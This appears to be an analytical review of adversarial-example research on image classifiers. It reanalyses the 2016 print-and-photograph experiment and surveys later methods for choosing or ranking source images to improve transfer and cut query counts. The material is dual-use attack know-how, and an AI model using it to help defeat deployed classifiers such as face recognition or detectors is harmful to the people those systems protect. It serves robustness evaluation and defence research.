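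Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this result. They suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler perturbations, which a camera is more likely to destroy. To reach very high confidence, these methods make many pixel adjustments that depend closely on one another, and the adjustments do not survive printing and photographing. An attacker who selects for confidence would therefore also select the most fragile images. The fast method changes every pixel value in one coarse step of up to 16 units, so its confident successes would not depend on such fine adjustment.

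*Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*, a 2016 blog post, notes that the fast method's images differ most visibly from the originals, which makes them easier for a suspicious person to notice. An update to the post reports that a revised version of the paper includes a test of the prints on an open-source image-recognition app. The prints fooled the app too, although it used a differently trained model.

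The error rates don't show whether a photograph gets the same wrong label as the file, a question the same post raises. The answer would have helped to test the explanation. If the least-likely-class method makes the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane on file, and the photograph gets the same label, the perturbation has survived being photographed. If the classifier labels the photograph as a different breed of dog, the camera alone may have caused the error. Without the labels, the camera's share of the errors can be estimated only from the clean prints.

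### Subtracting the errors on clean prints

Inception v3 also misclassified many photographs of clean prints, though far less often in the prefiltered case for the two iterative methods. The last column below, which is not in the paper, subtracts the error rate on clean photographs from the error rate on adversarial ones, using the published figures for ε = 16.

| Method | Case | Error, adversarial photographs | Error, clean photographs | Difference (points) |
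|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Average | 63.6% | 20.2% | 43.4 |
| | Prefiltered | 94.9% | 18.2% | 76.7 |
| **Basic iterative** | Average | 51.0% | 27.1% | 23.9 |
| | Prefiltered | 40.0% | 6.7% | 33.3 |
| **Least-likely class** | Average | 40.0% | 28.9% | 11.1 |
| | Prefiltered | 12.5% | 4.2% | 8.3 |

By this measure, filtering seems to help the basic iterative method and make little difference to the least-likely-class method. For the latter, the error rate on adversarial photographs fell by 27.5 points between the two cases, which makes filtering look harmful to the attack, but the error rate on clean photographs fell by 24.7 points, about nine-tenths as much.

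Most of this again comes from which images are counted in the denominator. In the average case, Inception v3 misclassified 18.6 per cent of the pictures used for the basic iterative method and 20.6 per cent of those used for the least-likely-class method before anyone altered or printed them. It presumably still misclassifies most of these pictures in the photographs, and the filter removes them all.

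A smaller part may come from the camera. Pictures that pass the filter may be easier than average, especially if the confidence threshold also applied to the clean versions, and easy pictures should survive a poor photograph better. Three other studies make this plausible:

- Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, compressed clean ImageNet pictures and found that the classifier's probabilities changed least for those it had labelled with high confidence.
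- Baek and colleagues found that a classifier's confidence separated the photographs it labelled correctly from those it got wrong more clearly than a newer measure designed to detect unfamiliar pictures.
- *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) shows how much the choice of pictures can matter without any attack. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and keeping only the easiest candidate pictures restored it almost exactly.

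The fast method is an exception. In its prefiltered case, Inception v3 misclassified 18.2 per cent of the photographs of clean images, although it had labelled all the original files correctly. The fast method takes a single coarse step, so it probably produces a confident error, with the true label outside the top five, only on images the classifier was already close to misclassifying. Photographing such an image, even without the adversarial change, may be enough to cause an error.

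The smaller budgets give much the same result. This table shows the difference between adversarial and clean error rates, in points, for all four.

| Method | Case | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Average | 11.2 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 43.4 |
| | Prefiltered | 39.4 | 49.0 | 62.5 | 76.7 |
| **Basic iterative** | Average | 8.1 | 15.7 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| | Prefiltered | 13.1 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
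| **Least-likely class** | Average | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| | Prefiltered | −0.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 8.3 |

Before the subtraction, filtering lowers the error rate of both iterative methods at all four budgets. After it, the basic iterative method does better with filtering at three of the four budgets, and the least-likely-class method changes by less than 4 points at every budget. For the fast method, filtering adds 28 to 41 points throughout. The table also shows that the least-likely-class attack had little effect at small budgets. With ε = 4, the average-case error rate was 24.2 per cent on its photographs and 23.2 per cent on clean photographs.

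Subtraction is a rough correction because it assumes that every print misclassified when clean would also be misclassified when perturbed. Dividing the difference by the accuracy on clean photographs estimates the success rate among prints that the classifier gets right when clean. With ε = 16, moving from random to selected images raises that estimate from 54 to 94 per cent for the fast method and from 33 to 36 per cent for the basic iterative method. The estimate falls from 16 to 9 per cent for the least-likely-class method, so some of the reversal may remain for that method.

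The samples are too small to settle differences of that size. With the discarded photographs excluded, the percentages for ε = 16 fit totals of between 90 and 99 pictures. A rate near 50 per cent on that many pictures has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the margin for a difference between two such rates is wider. The raw drop from 51.0 to 40.0 per cent for the basic iterative method has a margin of about 14 points, so chance alone could explain it, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because the drops at ε = 2 and ε = 4 are larger. The least-likely-class method's drop of 27.5 points, with a margin of about 12, is too large for chance. After the subtraction, neither iterative method shows a clear change. The basic iterative method gains 9 points with a margin of at least 13, and the least-likely-class method loses 3 with a margin of at least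 8.

### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues have better evidence for their explanation in another measure, which leaves out pictures that were wrong from the start. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after some transformation T, such as printing and photographing. Write C(X, y) = 1 if the classifier gives image X the label y, and 0 if it does not. For n pictures with true labels y, the destruction rate is

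$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big[1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big]\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big[1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big]}$$

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial pictures that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation, such as being photographed. It counts only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. If there are 80 such pictures and the classifier labels 60 of their photographs correctly, the destruction rate is 75 per cent.

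| Method, ε = 16 | Average case | Prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| **Basic iterative** | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| **Least-likely class** | 72.2% | 87.5% |

For both iterative methods, photographing the images undid a larger share of the prefiltered successes than of the ordinary ones. One would expect this if the iterative images that are misclassified with high confidence depend on fragile patterns. Pictures that were misclassified before the attack cannot explain the difference, since neither column contains any.

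But the destruction rate still counts errors caused by the camera as if the attack had survived. Suppose that printing erases the perturbations completely, so that adversarial prints look exactly like clean ones. If the classifier misreads 10 per cent of clean prints, it will also misread 10 per cent of the adversarial ones, and the destruction rate will be 90 per cent instead of 100. With easier pictures, of which the classifier misreads only 5 per cent, the rate will be 95 per cent, even though the perturbations are equally fragile.

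The clean prints show roughly how large this effect is. Of the random pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly as files, it mislabelled roughly 10 per cent after they were photographed. In the prefiltered case, it mislabelled 6.7 per cent for the basic iterative method and 4.2 per cent for the least-likely-class method. If the camera had erased every perturbation, the destruction rates in the two cases would still have differed by about 4 points for the first method and 6 for the second. The measured differences are 20 and 15 points, so the camera's own errors explain only a minor part of them.

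The rest has two possible causes, which the destruction rate cannot distinguish. The perturbations on the selected pictures may be more fragile, as the authors think. Or, if the classifier is very sure of a clean picture, the camera may need to remove less of the perturbation before the true label returns to first place. The differences are also barely statistically significant. The average-case destruction rates are based on only about 50 pictures for the basic iterative method and 70 for the least-likely-class method, so the 95 per cent ranges for the two increases are roughly 3 to 36 points and 3 to 28 points.

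Separating the causes would require keeping the pictures the same and changing only the attack's confidence. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) come close to this in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They repeated the 2016 experiment with ResNet-50, an office laser printer, an iPhone and six ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 labelled the same five of the six clean pictures correctly as files and as photographs. They then ran PGD, which works much like the basic iterative method, for 12 steps. On files, accuracy fell to zero within two steps, and the later steps strengthened the perturbations further. That extra strength did not carry over to the photographs, where ResNet-50 still labelled two or three of the six correctly.

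The later steps worked on the same six pictures, so the choice of pictures cannot explain why those steps did not help once the pictures were photographed. This supports the authors' view that extra confidence on a file helps little after the image passes through a camera. It does not fully explain the reversal, because selection would lower the success rate only if the extra confidence did harm. The single-step attack did not survive photographing any better in this test, either. With budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, ResNet-50 correctly labelled four, three, three and two of the single-step attack's photographs, and three, three, three and two of PGD's. With only six pictures, these figures are weak evidence about which method is better. Xu and colleagues also built attacks that allow for the camera's distortions, and those did much better on the photographs.

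Iterative perturbations can be fragile when printed and photographed but still transfer well between classifiers. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Wu, Zhu and colleagues built images on one classifier and tried them on others. Contrary to an earlier finding, the iterative attack transferred better than the single-step attack in most cases. Between two versions of a network called DenseNet, for example, the iterative attack succeeded 73.6 per cent of the time and the single-step attack 38.5 per cent. For some other pairs of networks, the single-step attack transferred better.

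### The fast method can show the reversal too

Fine adjustment over many steps cannot be the whole explanation, because filtering sometimes hurts the fast method, which takes only one step, by the top-5 measure. With ε = 4, the fast method's top-5 error rate on photographs was 20.6 per cent in the average case and 8.8 per cent in the prefiltered case. On the same photographs, filtering was a clear advantage by the top-1 measure, with error rates of 47.1 per cent in the average case and 67.6 per cent in the prefiltered case.

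The difference comes from where the classifier ranked the true label. In the digital files, every prefiltered picture had its true label outside the top five. Photographing the pictures weakened the perturbation enough that the true label returned to the top five in 91.2 per cent of the photographs, though often not to first place.

Errors on clean photographs account for much of this reversal as well. The top-5 error rate on the clean photographs was 9.8 per cent in the average case and zero in the prefiltered case, so the differences between adversarial and clean photographs are 10.8 and 8.8 percentage points. With ε = 2, the error rate on adversarial photographs falls from 21.2 to 8.1 per cent, but the difference from the corresponding clean photographs is 7.1 points in both cases. With ε = 16, the fast method's top-5 error rate rises with filtering, from 32.3 to 60.6 per cent.

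These results may be explained by how much of the perturbation remains after the image is photographed. A coarse change of 16 units leaves enough to cause errors even on pictures that the classifier usually gets right, so an attacker gains by selecting the pictures on which it works best. When little remains, most errors are ones the classifier would have made anyway, and the filter has removed the pictures most likely to produce them. To gain from selection in that case, an attacker needs a better way to choose images than the classifier's confidence on the digital file, such as a later method that predicts which ones will still fool the classifier when photographed.

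### Blur, noise, JPEG compression and brightness

Printing and photographing an image distorts it in several ways at once. To find out which distortions undo an attack, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler ones to image files: changes in brightness and contrast, Gaussian blur (which averages neighbouring pixels), Gaussian noise (which adds a random amount to each value) and JPEG compression. They used the same 1,000 randomly chosen validation pictures for every combination of attack and distortion, so differences between attacks are not due to different pictures.

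With ε = 16, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the successful attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20 per cent of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80 or 90 per cent for the iterative methods, but none of them undid every successful attack.

As in the photographs, the fast method's images were the most durable of the three and the least-likely-class method's were the least durable. This is good evidence for one half of the authors' explanation, that iterative perturbations are easier to destroy. The tests did not compare confident images with less confident ones, so they don't provide evidence for the other half, that the most confident iterative perturbations are the easiest of all to destroy.

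The top-5 destruction rate was usually higher than the top-1 rate, since the true label does not have to return to first place.

Dziugaite and colleagues show that how well JPEG compression counters an attack depends heavily on the attack's budget, ε. They used the fast method to attack the whole ImageNet validation set on OverFeat, an older network, and measured the probability of the network's original top label. That probability averaged about 0.6 on clean pictures. An attack with ε = 1 reduced it to below 0.15, and compressing the attacked pictures brought it back to just over 0.4. With ε = 5 or 10, compression barely raised it.

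Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would repair the attacked pictures as well as JPEG compression did. For each attacked picture, they took the changes that compression had made to the pixel values, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the picture. The probability of the original label did not recover, and on average fell further. The repair therefore depends on where JPEG compression makes its changes, although the researchers could not explain why compression reverses small perturbations.

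## Attackers who choose which image to attack

An attacker who can choose among many pictures may succeed far more often than average, but needs some way to predict which pictures will work. In the 2016 photograph experiment, the classifier's confidence on the image file was a poor predictor for two of the three attacks. Researchers have since found better ones. In one test, 20 per cent of adversarial images fooled a classifier the attacker had no access to, but among the 5 per cent ranked most likely to work, 95 per cent did.

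### Two uses for the same filter

Researchers who want a success rate that describes the classifier or the attack remove pictures that would distort it. They remove pictures the classifier already gets wrong, and sometimes pictures so close to being misclassified that random noise would be enough to cause an error. An attacker wants to keep these close pictures because they need the least work.

A rate measured after filtering can therefore be too low or too high. If a paper removes the pictures that are easiest to attack and then reports a rate of 25 per cent, an attacker who can choose any picture will probably succeed more often. A rate based only on the pictures where the attack worked best is too high for an attacker who must disguise one given photograph.

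Selection helps the attacker only if the score used to select predicts success on the victim's classifier. Suppose that a share p of all the adversarial images would fool the victim, and that the attacker sends only the fraction q with the highest scores. If this fraction contains a share r of all the images that would succeed, the success rate among the images sent is

$$p_{\text{sent}} = \frac{p\,r}{q}$$

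The attacker gains only if r is larger than q. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adversarial images would fool the victim, and the attacker uses a score to choose 100 to send. If the score is unrelated to success, those 100 will include, on average, a tenth of the 200, so the success rate stays at 20 per cent. If they include 80 of the 200, the rate rises to 80 per cent. If the score favours images that fool only the attacker's own model, they may include fewer than 20, which is worse than choosing at random.

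The formula also limits the success rate, because r cannot exceed 1. If only 3 per cent of the images would succeed and the attacker has to send 20 per cent of all the images, even a perfect ranking gives a success rate of 15 per cent.

### Fragile and hard photographs

Some pictures are far easier than others to alter so that a classifier mislabels them. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) measured this on the 19,025 photographs mentioned earlier, the 38 per cent of ImageNet's validation set that seven classifiers all label correctly. The seven range from AlexNet, an early network, to two vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

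They first disturbed the photographs without any attack, by adding random noise or making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount. They never changed a value by more than 38 units. At least one classifier changed its label for 9,615 photographs, about half. They call these photographs fragile and the other 9,410 hard. The test is lenient because a photograph counts as fragile if any of many disturbances changes the label from any of the seven classifiers. Even so, it shows that all seven can label a photograph correctly when it is close to being misclassified.

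They then altered every photograph to fool each of the seven classifiers in turn and tested the altered versions on the other six, giving 42 pairs of surrogate and victim. Averaged over three attack methods, the altered versions of 585 photographs fooled the victim in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, and those of 1,743 did so in more than 25. The photographs whose altered versions fooled victims most often also tended to need the smallest changes.

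Running 42 attacks on every photograph takes a lot of computation, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a sign of fragility that needs less. They divided the classifier's second-highest probability for the clean photograph by its highest. A ratio near 1 means that the classifier almost chose another label. The table shows how often PGD images transferred when they were made from the tenth of photographs with the lowest ratio, from all photographs, and from the tenth with the highest ratio.

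| Surrogate and victim | Lowest tenth (hard) | All photographs | Highest tenth (fragile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50** | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| **ViT-L to AlexNet** | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| **ViT-L to ViT-B** | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |

In the last row, the surrogate and the victim are a larger and a smaller version of the same transformer. Most images transfer anyway, so the choice of photograph matters less. The choice also matters less when the attack is stronger. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, a variant of the iterative method that carries momentum from one step to the next succeeded on 53.2 per cent of the hard tenth, 68.2 per cent of all photographs and 81.7 per cent of the fragile tenth.

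All these rates are somewhat higher than an attacker who cannot query the victim would achieve. The researchers tested the image on the victim after each of the 50 steps and counted a success if it fooled the victim at any step. An attacker without query access has to pick one version without knowing which of them works.

To save computation, most studies attack only a sample of the suitable photographs, often 1,000. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples and found that the highest and lowest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Their detailed results contain a slightly wider gap, from 41.2 to 54.8 per cent, for images made to fool AlexNet and tried on another network, SqueezeNet. They warn that two papers could reach conflicting results because they sampled different photographs.

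That risk is smaller than it looks from the figure, which compares the two most extreme of 10,000 samples. Chance alone produces a gap of about that size. A single random sample of 1,000 would usually land within about 3 points of the true average. Deliberate choice can have a much larger effect. The average transfer rate from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 is 29.4 per cent, and an attacker who keeps only the most fragile tenth of the images raises it to 69.2 per cent. Removing both that tenth and the hardest tenth, as a researcher might do to get steadier results, lowers it only to 27.1 per cent.

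A study of fragile pictures also needs to exclude those the classifier gets wrong without an attack, or it will count errors the attack didn't cause. Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, ran 40 variants of 17 attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, using three networks as both surrogates and victims. Most pictures produced errors with about 10 of the 40 variants, but 23 produced errors on every victim with every attack. Idika and Akturk take this as evidence that some inputs are inherently sensitive. However, they describe no step that removes pictures a victim had misclassified when clean, and their three networks misclassified 33, 24 and 14 per cent of clean test pictures. If those errors were independent, all three networks would misclassify about 6 of the 500 pictures without any attack. Networks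 tend to fail on the same pictures, so the real number is probably higher and may account for many of the 23.

### Ranking images without the victim's model

An attacker who relies on transfer cannot see the victim classifier's confidence and can only test images on surrogates. The simplest filter is to keep the images that fool the surrogate on which the attacker made them. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023) trained two copies of ResNet-50 on the same pictures and attacked one of them, the surrogate, using PGD with a budget of 1 unit out of 255. The images fooled the surrogate 98 per cent of the time and the other copy about 20 per cent of the time. Discarding the 2 per cent that failed on the surrogate could hardly raise the success rate on the other copy.

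Levy and colleagues start from what the attacker does know. The victim's classifier is one of a set F of possible classifiers, all of which fit the attacker's information about it, for example that it sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories. The expected transferability of an adversarial image x′ with true label y is the probability that it fools a classifier f drawn at random from this set:

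$$S(x') = P_{f \sim F}\big(f(x') \neq y\big)$$

Nobody can test an image on every possible classifier, so the second step is to estimate S from a few. The attacker makes the image on one surrogate and tries it on m others:

$$\hat{S}(x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f_j(x') \neq y\big]$$

The symbol in bold is 1 if classifier j misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise. Training many surrogates is slow (one ResNet-50 can take four days on common hardware), but with only a few, this estimate is too coarse. With three surrogates, it can take only four values. If 1,000 images fool all three, they all score 1, and an attacker who wants the best 100 has to pick among them at random.

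The third step breaks these ties by using probabilities in place of right and wrong answers:

$$\hat{S}(x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\big)$$

Suppose two images both fool all three surrogates. If the surrogates give the true label an average probability of 0.4 on the first image and 0.05 on the second, the scores are 0.6 and 0.95, and the attacker sends the second. In the test with the two copies of ResNet-50, this version of the score ranked the images better than the coarse one, especially near the top of the list.

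Finally, the attacker sorts the images by score and sends the best k. Transferability at k is the share of these that fool the victim's classifier f:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in \text{top } k} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \neq y\big]$$

If k equals the total number of images, this is the ordinary transfer rate. Levy and colleagues recommend that defenders also test their classifiers on the top k, since a real attacker is likely to send the best images available.

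In their main experiments, they used one surrogate to produce the images and three others to rank them. The victim's classifier had a different design from all four, except in some cases where one of the ranking models was a smaller or larger version of the victim's transformer. They removed every picture that was misclassified when clean and counted any wrong label as a success. The attack was PGD, with a budget of 4 units out of 255. The first and third rows of the table are for DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a transformer called Swin as the victim. The second row averages the published figures for all 25 pairs of ImageNet classifiers.

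| Pictures | All images | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, DenseNet-121 to Swin** | 20.2% | 74.9% | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| **ImageNet, average of 25 pairs** | 33% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| **Road signs, DenseNet-121 to Swin** | 3.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

In the first row, the top fifth of the list contains about three-quarters of the images that would have fooled the victim. On road signs the rates are lower, mainly because so few images transfer. Even if all the images that transfer had been in the top 5 per cent, the rate there would have been 67 per cent, so the ranking was close to perfect for this pair. However, the top 5 per cent is only about 15 images.

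The ranking worked about equally well for the single-step attack, which had a 95.3 per cent success rate on the top-ranked 5 per cent of images for the pair in the first row. In the 2016 photograph experiment, selection clearly helped only the single-step attack. But that experiment selected images using one classifier's outputs on the image files, and the images then had to remain effective after being photographed.

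A high rate near the top of the list does not help every attacker. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the ranking can favour pictures of things that classifiers easily confuse. Levy and colleagues say the method could be adapted to an attacker who needs one particular label, but they did not test this.

### Whose confidence predicts success

Levy and colleagues compared their ranking with two simpler ones that use a single surrogate and the clean picture. One ranks pictures higher if the surrogate gives their true label a low probability, much as in the work on fragile photographs. The other ranks pictures higher if random noise strongly affects the surrogate's confidence. Only 45 of 100 combinations of classifiers and data sets gave a useful ranking, and only for the top picture. An attacker could not have known in advance which of the two methods would work.

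In a smaller test, the researchers measured the difference using 100 pictures for each pair of classifiers. They made 27 adversarial versions of each picture, kept the most promising one, and then ranked the pictures. The table shows how often the top 20 pictures fooled the victim on ImageNet, averaged over the same 25 pairs.

| Ranking method | Success rate, top 20 of 100 |
|---|---|
| **None (average of all images)** | 33% |
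| **One surrogate's confidence on the clean picture** | 39% |
| **One surrogate's sensitivity to noise** | 34% |
| **Three surrogates' probabilities on the adversarial image** | 83% |

In the work of Ozbulak and colleagues, confidence on the clean picture looked much more useful, separating a tenth of photographs with a 7 per cent transfer rate from a tenth with 69 per cent. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of confidence from the victim's own classifier. If that classifier is close to mislabelling a picture, a small change is enough to fool it. A surrogate's low confidence on the same picture may come from accidents of its own training, and the victim may still classify the picture with high confidence.

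Unlike the simpler rankings, the successful one uses several surrogates and is based on the finished adversarial image. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributes. Both should help, because averaging over several classifiers reduces the influence of any one classifier's peculiarities, and the adversarial image contains information about the attack that the clean image lacks.

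*SEP-Attack* (2026), which attacks text classifiers, adds another kind of averaging. It swaps synonyms into each altered text to make slightly different versions, scores the text by how well those versions do against a group of surrogates, and sends only the top K texts. The reason given is that a text may fool the surrogates but stop working after any small change, and such a text may also fail on the victim. Kurakin and colleagues suspected something similar of the most confident images in their iterative attacks.

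Some recent work tries to estimate how vulnerable a picture is before anyone attacks it. *OTI* (2026) proposes a measure that needs no classifier. The measure is based on the observation that pictures with small objects and weak textures are hard to classify, which makes them easier to attack, and the paper lists selecting the most vulnerable images as one of its uses. An earlier method by Raina and Gales (2023) uses attacks on known models to train a program to recognise vulnerable pictures, then applies it to new pictures and new models. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) studies programs that detect people in pictures. It estimates how much computation an attack will need to hide a person from the detector, using only the detector's response to the clean picture. An attacker needs access to the detector to use this method, but could use a measure like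 *OTI* with only the pictures.

### When the picture is fixed

An attacker who must alter one particular medical scan or passport photograph cannot use these rankings to choose a different image, but can still make several adversarial versions of it and send the most promising. Levy and colleagues tested this with the 27 versions of each picture, which they made by running PGD with random starting points, different step sizes and 10 to 20 steps. In many cases, sending the highest-ranked version raised the success rate only modestly. The gain was largest when the surrogate had the same design as the victim's classifier, a match that an attacker without inside knowledge would seldom achieve.

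Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, provide data that help explain why. They took 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, made 100 adversarial versions of each using one surrogate network, and tried all 100,000 images on 100 other networks. The other networks had the same design and training data as the surrogate and differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For each image, they recorded the share of these networks it fooled.

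This share had an average standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same digit and a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the images. In a similar test with 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the two figures were 0.19 and 0.45. Most of the variation is therefore between source pictures, and an attacker who must use one particular picture can exploit only the small variation among its versions. That variation was larger for CIFAR-10, where different versions of one picture often fooled different networks.

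Levy and colleagues conclude that the ranking is remarkably effective for a single specific sample, but these results don't justify that much optimism about fixed pictures. The large gains in the test with 100 pictures came after the researchers had chosen the best version of each picture and then the best pictures. The top fifth then succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Choosing pictures alone had given 88 per cent in the larger test, so there is no sign that choosing the version added anything.

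### Good odds and certainty

Katzir and Elovici argue that nobody can predict whether a particular adversarial image will fool a particular classifier without knowing that classifier's parameters, and that transfer is therefore far less dangerous than most researchers believe.

Their argument begins with the decision boundary, the border between inputs that a classifier labels differently. An adversarial image transfers if the victim's boundary, like the surrogate's, runs between that image and the source image. The boundary's position depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used to start training. Where training examples are sparse, it depends mostly on those random numbers. An attacker might find out the data and the algorithm, but cannot find out the random numbers.

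To test this, they trained two surrogates that differed only in their random start, attacked the same 100 CIFAR-10 pictures on both with identical settings, and tested the resulting images on 100 other networks. The two surrogates led to the same outcome in 80 per cent of cases, but most of these were images that fooled none of the networks. Among images that fooled at least one network when made on at least one of the surrogates, the agreement was 27 per cent, and for attacks that needed one particular wrong label it was 14 per cent.

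This is strong evidence against relying on a single surrogate, but weaker evidence against ranking with several, because averaging over surrogates is meant to cancel the effect of any one random start. The choice of attack may also matter. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which leaves the image just across the surrogate's boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary is enough to undo the attack. An attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget can move the image further past the boundary.

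In their results, most of the digits rarely transferred, and the average rate was only 8 per cent, but a very few digits fooled 80 per cent or more of the networks on average. An attacker who may pick any digit can look for these exceptions, which are useless to an attacker who must use a given digit.

The two papers therefore disagree mostly about the attacker. Katzir and Elovici have in mind a spy, or a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition, who would not accept a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The traveller has only one face and one attempt. Expected transferability offers good odds across a range of possible victims, but no certainty about any one of them. Those odds are enough for the content troll described earlier, who has thousands of pictures and loses little if one fails. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) repeats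 the complaint that researchers overstate the practical importance of transfer, and calls for tests that account for attackers who lose a lot when an attempt fails.

A ranking is also less useful when the surrogates differ from the victim. Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST images on 100 random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The images fooled the forests 74 per cent of the time and neural networks 8 per cent of the time. But the correlation between an image's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24, so a list ranked on one kind of classifier would be a weak guide to the other. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* reports a similar problem among detectors of fake pictures. It tested 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors and found that a detector that resists images made on one surrogate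 may still be fooled by images made on another.

### Ranking to save submissions

If the attacker can submit images to the victim's system and see the result, a good ranking reduces the number of submissions needed. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker with a pool of source images, called seeds, who wants a certain number of successes. Every submission costs money or risks detection, so the attacker should start with the easiest seeds. The paper calls this seed prioritisation.

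Their hardest test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures against a classifier trained on adversarial images. The attacker made an adversarial version of each picture using three normally trained surrogate models, then ranked the pictures by how many surrogates they fooled. Ties went to the pictures that had needed fewer PGD steps. The attacker can compute this ranking without submitting anything to the target classifier. The table shows the average number of submissions needed.

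| Successes wanted | In ranked order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| **10** | 20.4 | 100.8 |
| **20** | 54.2 | 199.6 |
| **50** | 218.2 | 496.6 |

About half of the first 20 images in the ranking fooled the classifier, compared with one in ten in random order. The advantage shrinks as the attacker seeks more successes, from a factor of about five for 10 successes to little more than two for 50, because only about 100 of the 1,000 images transfer and the clearest cases come early in the ranking.

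Better surrogates reduce the benefit of ranking. When Suya and colleagues replaced the three ordinary surrogates with two hardened ones, about 40 per cent of the images transferred. Ten successes then took 26.0 submissions in random order and 11.8 in ranked order. Compared with using ordinary surrogates in random order, changing the surrogates alone reduced submissions by about 74 per cent, and ranking alone reduced them by 80 per cent.

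In a second phase, the attacker returns to the images that failed and improves them with a long series of queries to the victim. The number of queries needed varies greatly from image to image. In one ImageNet test, the average was 14,828 queries per image, but the tenth of the images that needed the fewest averaged 1,522. An attacker who could identify those images in advance and attack only them would use about 90 per cent fewer queries per image.

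By this point the attacker has submitted every image once and, in this threat model, has seen the probabilities the victim's classifier assigned. Suya and colleagues used these probabilities to order the images, starting with those closest to being misclassified. The table shows how many queries the attacker needed for further successes on the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, after about 101 images had transferred directly.

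| Order of attack | 10 more successes | 100 more successes |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim's probabilities** | 1,248 | 6,229 |
| **PGD steps on the surrogates** | 3,465 | 51,962 |
| **Random** | 26,336 | 301,635 |

A single output from the victim was a better guide than everything the attacker could learn from the three surrogates. This agrees with the results on clean images, where the victim's confidence, but not a surrogate's, predicted transfer.

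The victim classifier's output can also mislead an attacker who uses it to choose images. On ImageNet, Suya and colleagues ranked unaltered photographs by how close the classifier was to giving the label the attacker wanted, which was always the least likely one. Attacking in that order took 32,490 queries to reach the first success, compared with 22,178 in random order. The ranking helped when the goal was 10 successes, which took 257,594 queries instead of 421,365. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classifiers fit natural photographs so closely that their outputs on those photographs reveal little about how hard an attack will be. The choice of label may also matter, because the least likely label has a probability close to zero on a clean photograph, whether the photograph is easy or hard to attack.

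With the full two-phase method, the first ImageNet success took 28 queries, compared with 15,046 when the images were attacked in random order. But the random-order attacker ran the long attack on each image before moving to the next, while the two-phase attacker first submitted every image once. About 3 of the 100 images transferred directly. Submitting each image once in random order would have found the first of these after about 25 queries, so the reduction on ImageNet came from trying the single-query attack first, and the ranking contributed nothing to it.

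## Attackers who know the model: how often hardened classifiers hold

Choosing easy pictures helps an attacker against any classifier, so researchers remove that choice when they test a defence. They draw the source images from a test set, fix the perturbation budget ε, give the attacker the classifier's parameters, and count any wrong label as a success. Few real attackers work under these rules, but the rules make defences comparable. An ordinary classifier tested this way mislabels almost every image. The best hardened classifiers on the main public leaderboard still correctly label about 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 62 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

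### Training on attacked pictures

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, which attacks the training pictures and teaches the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

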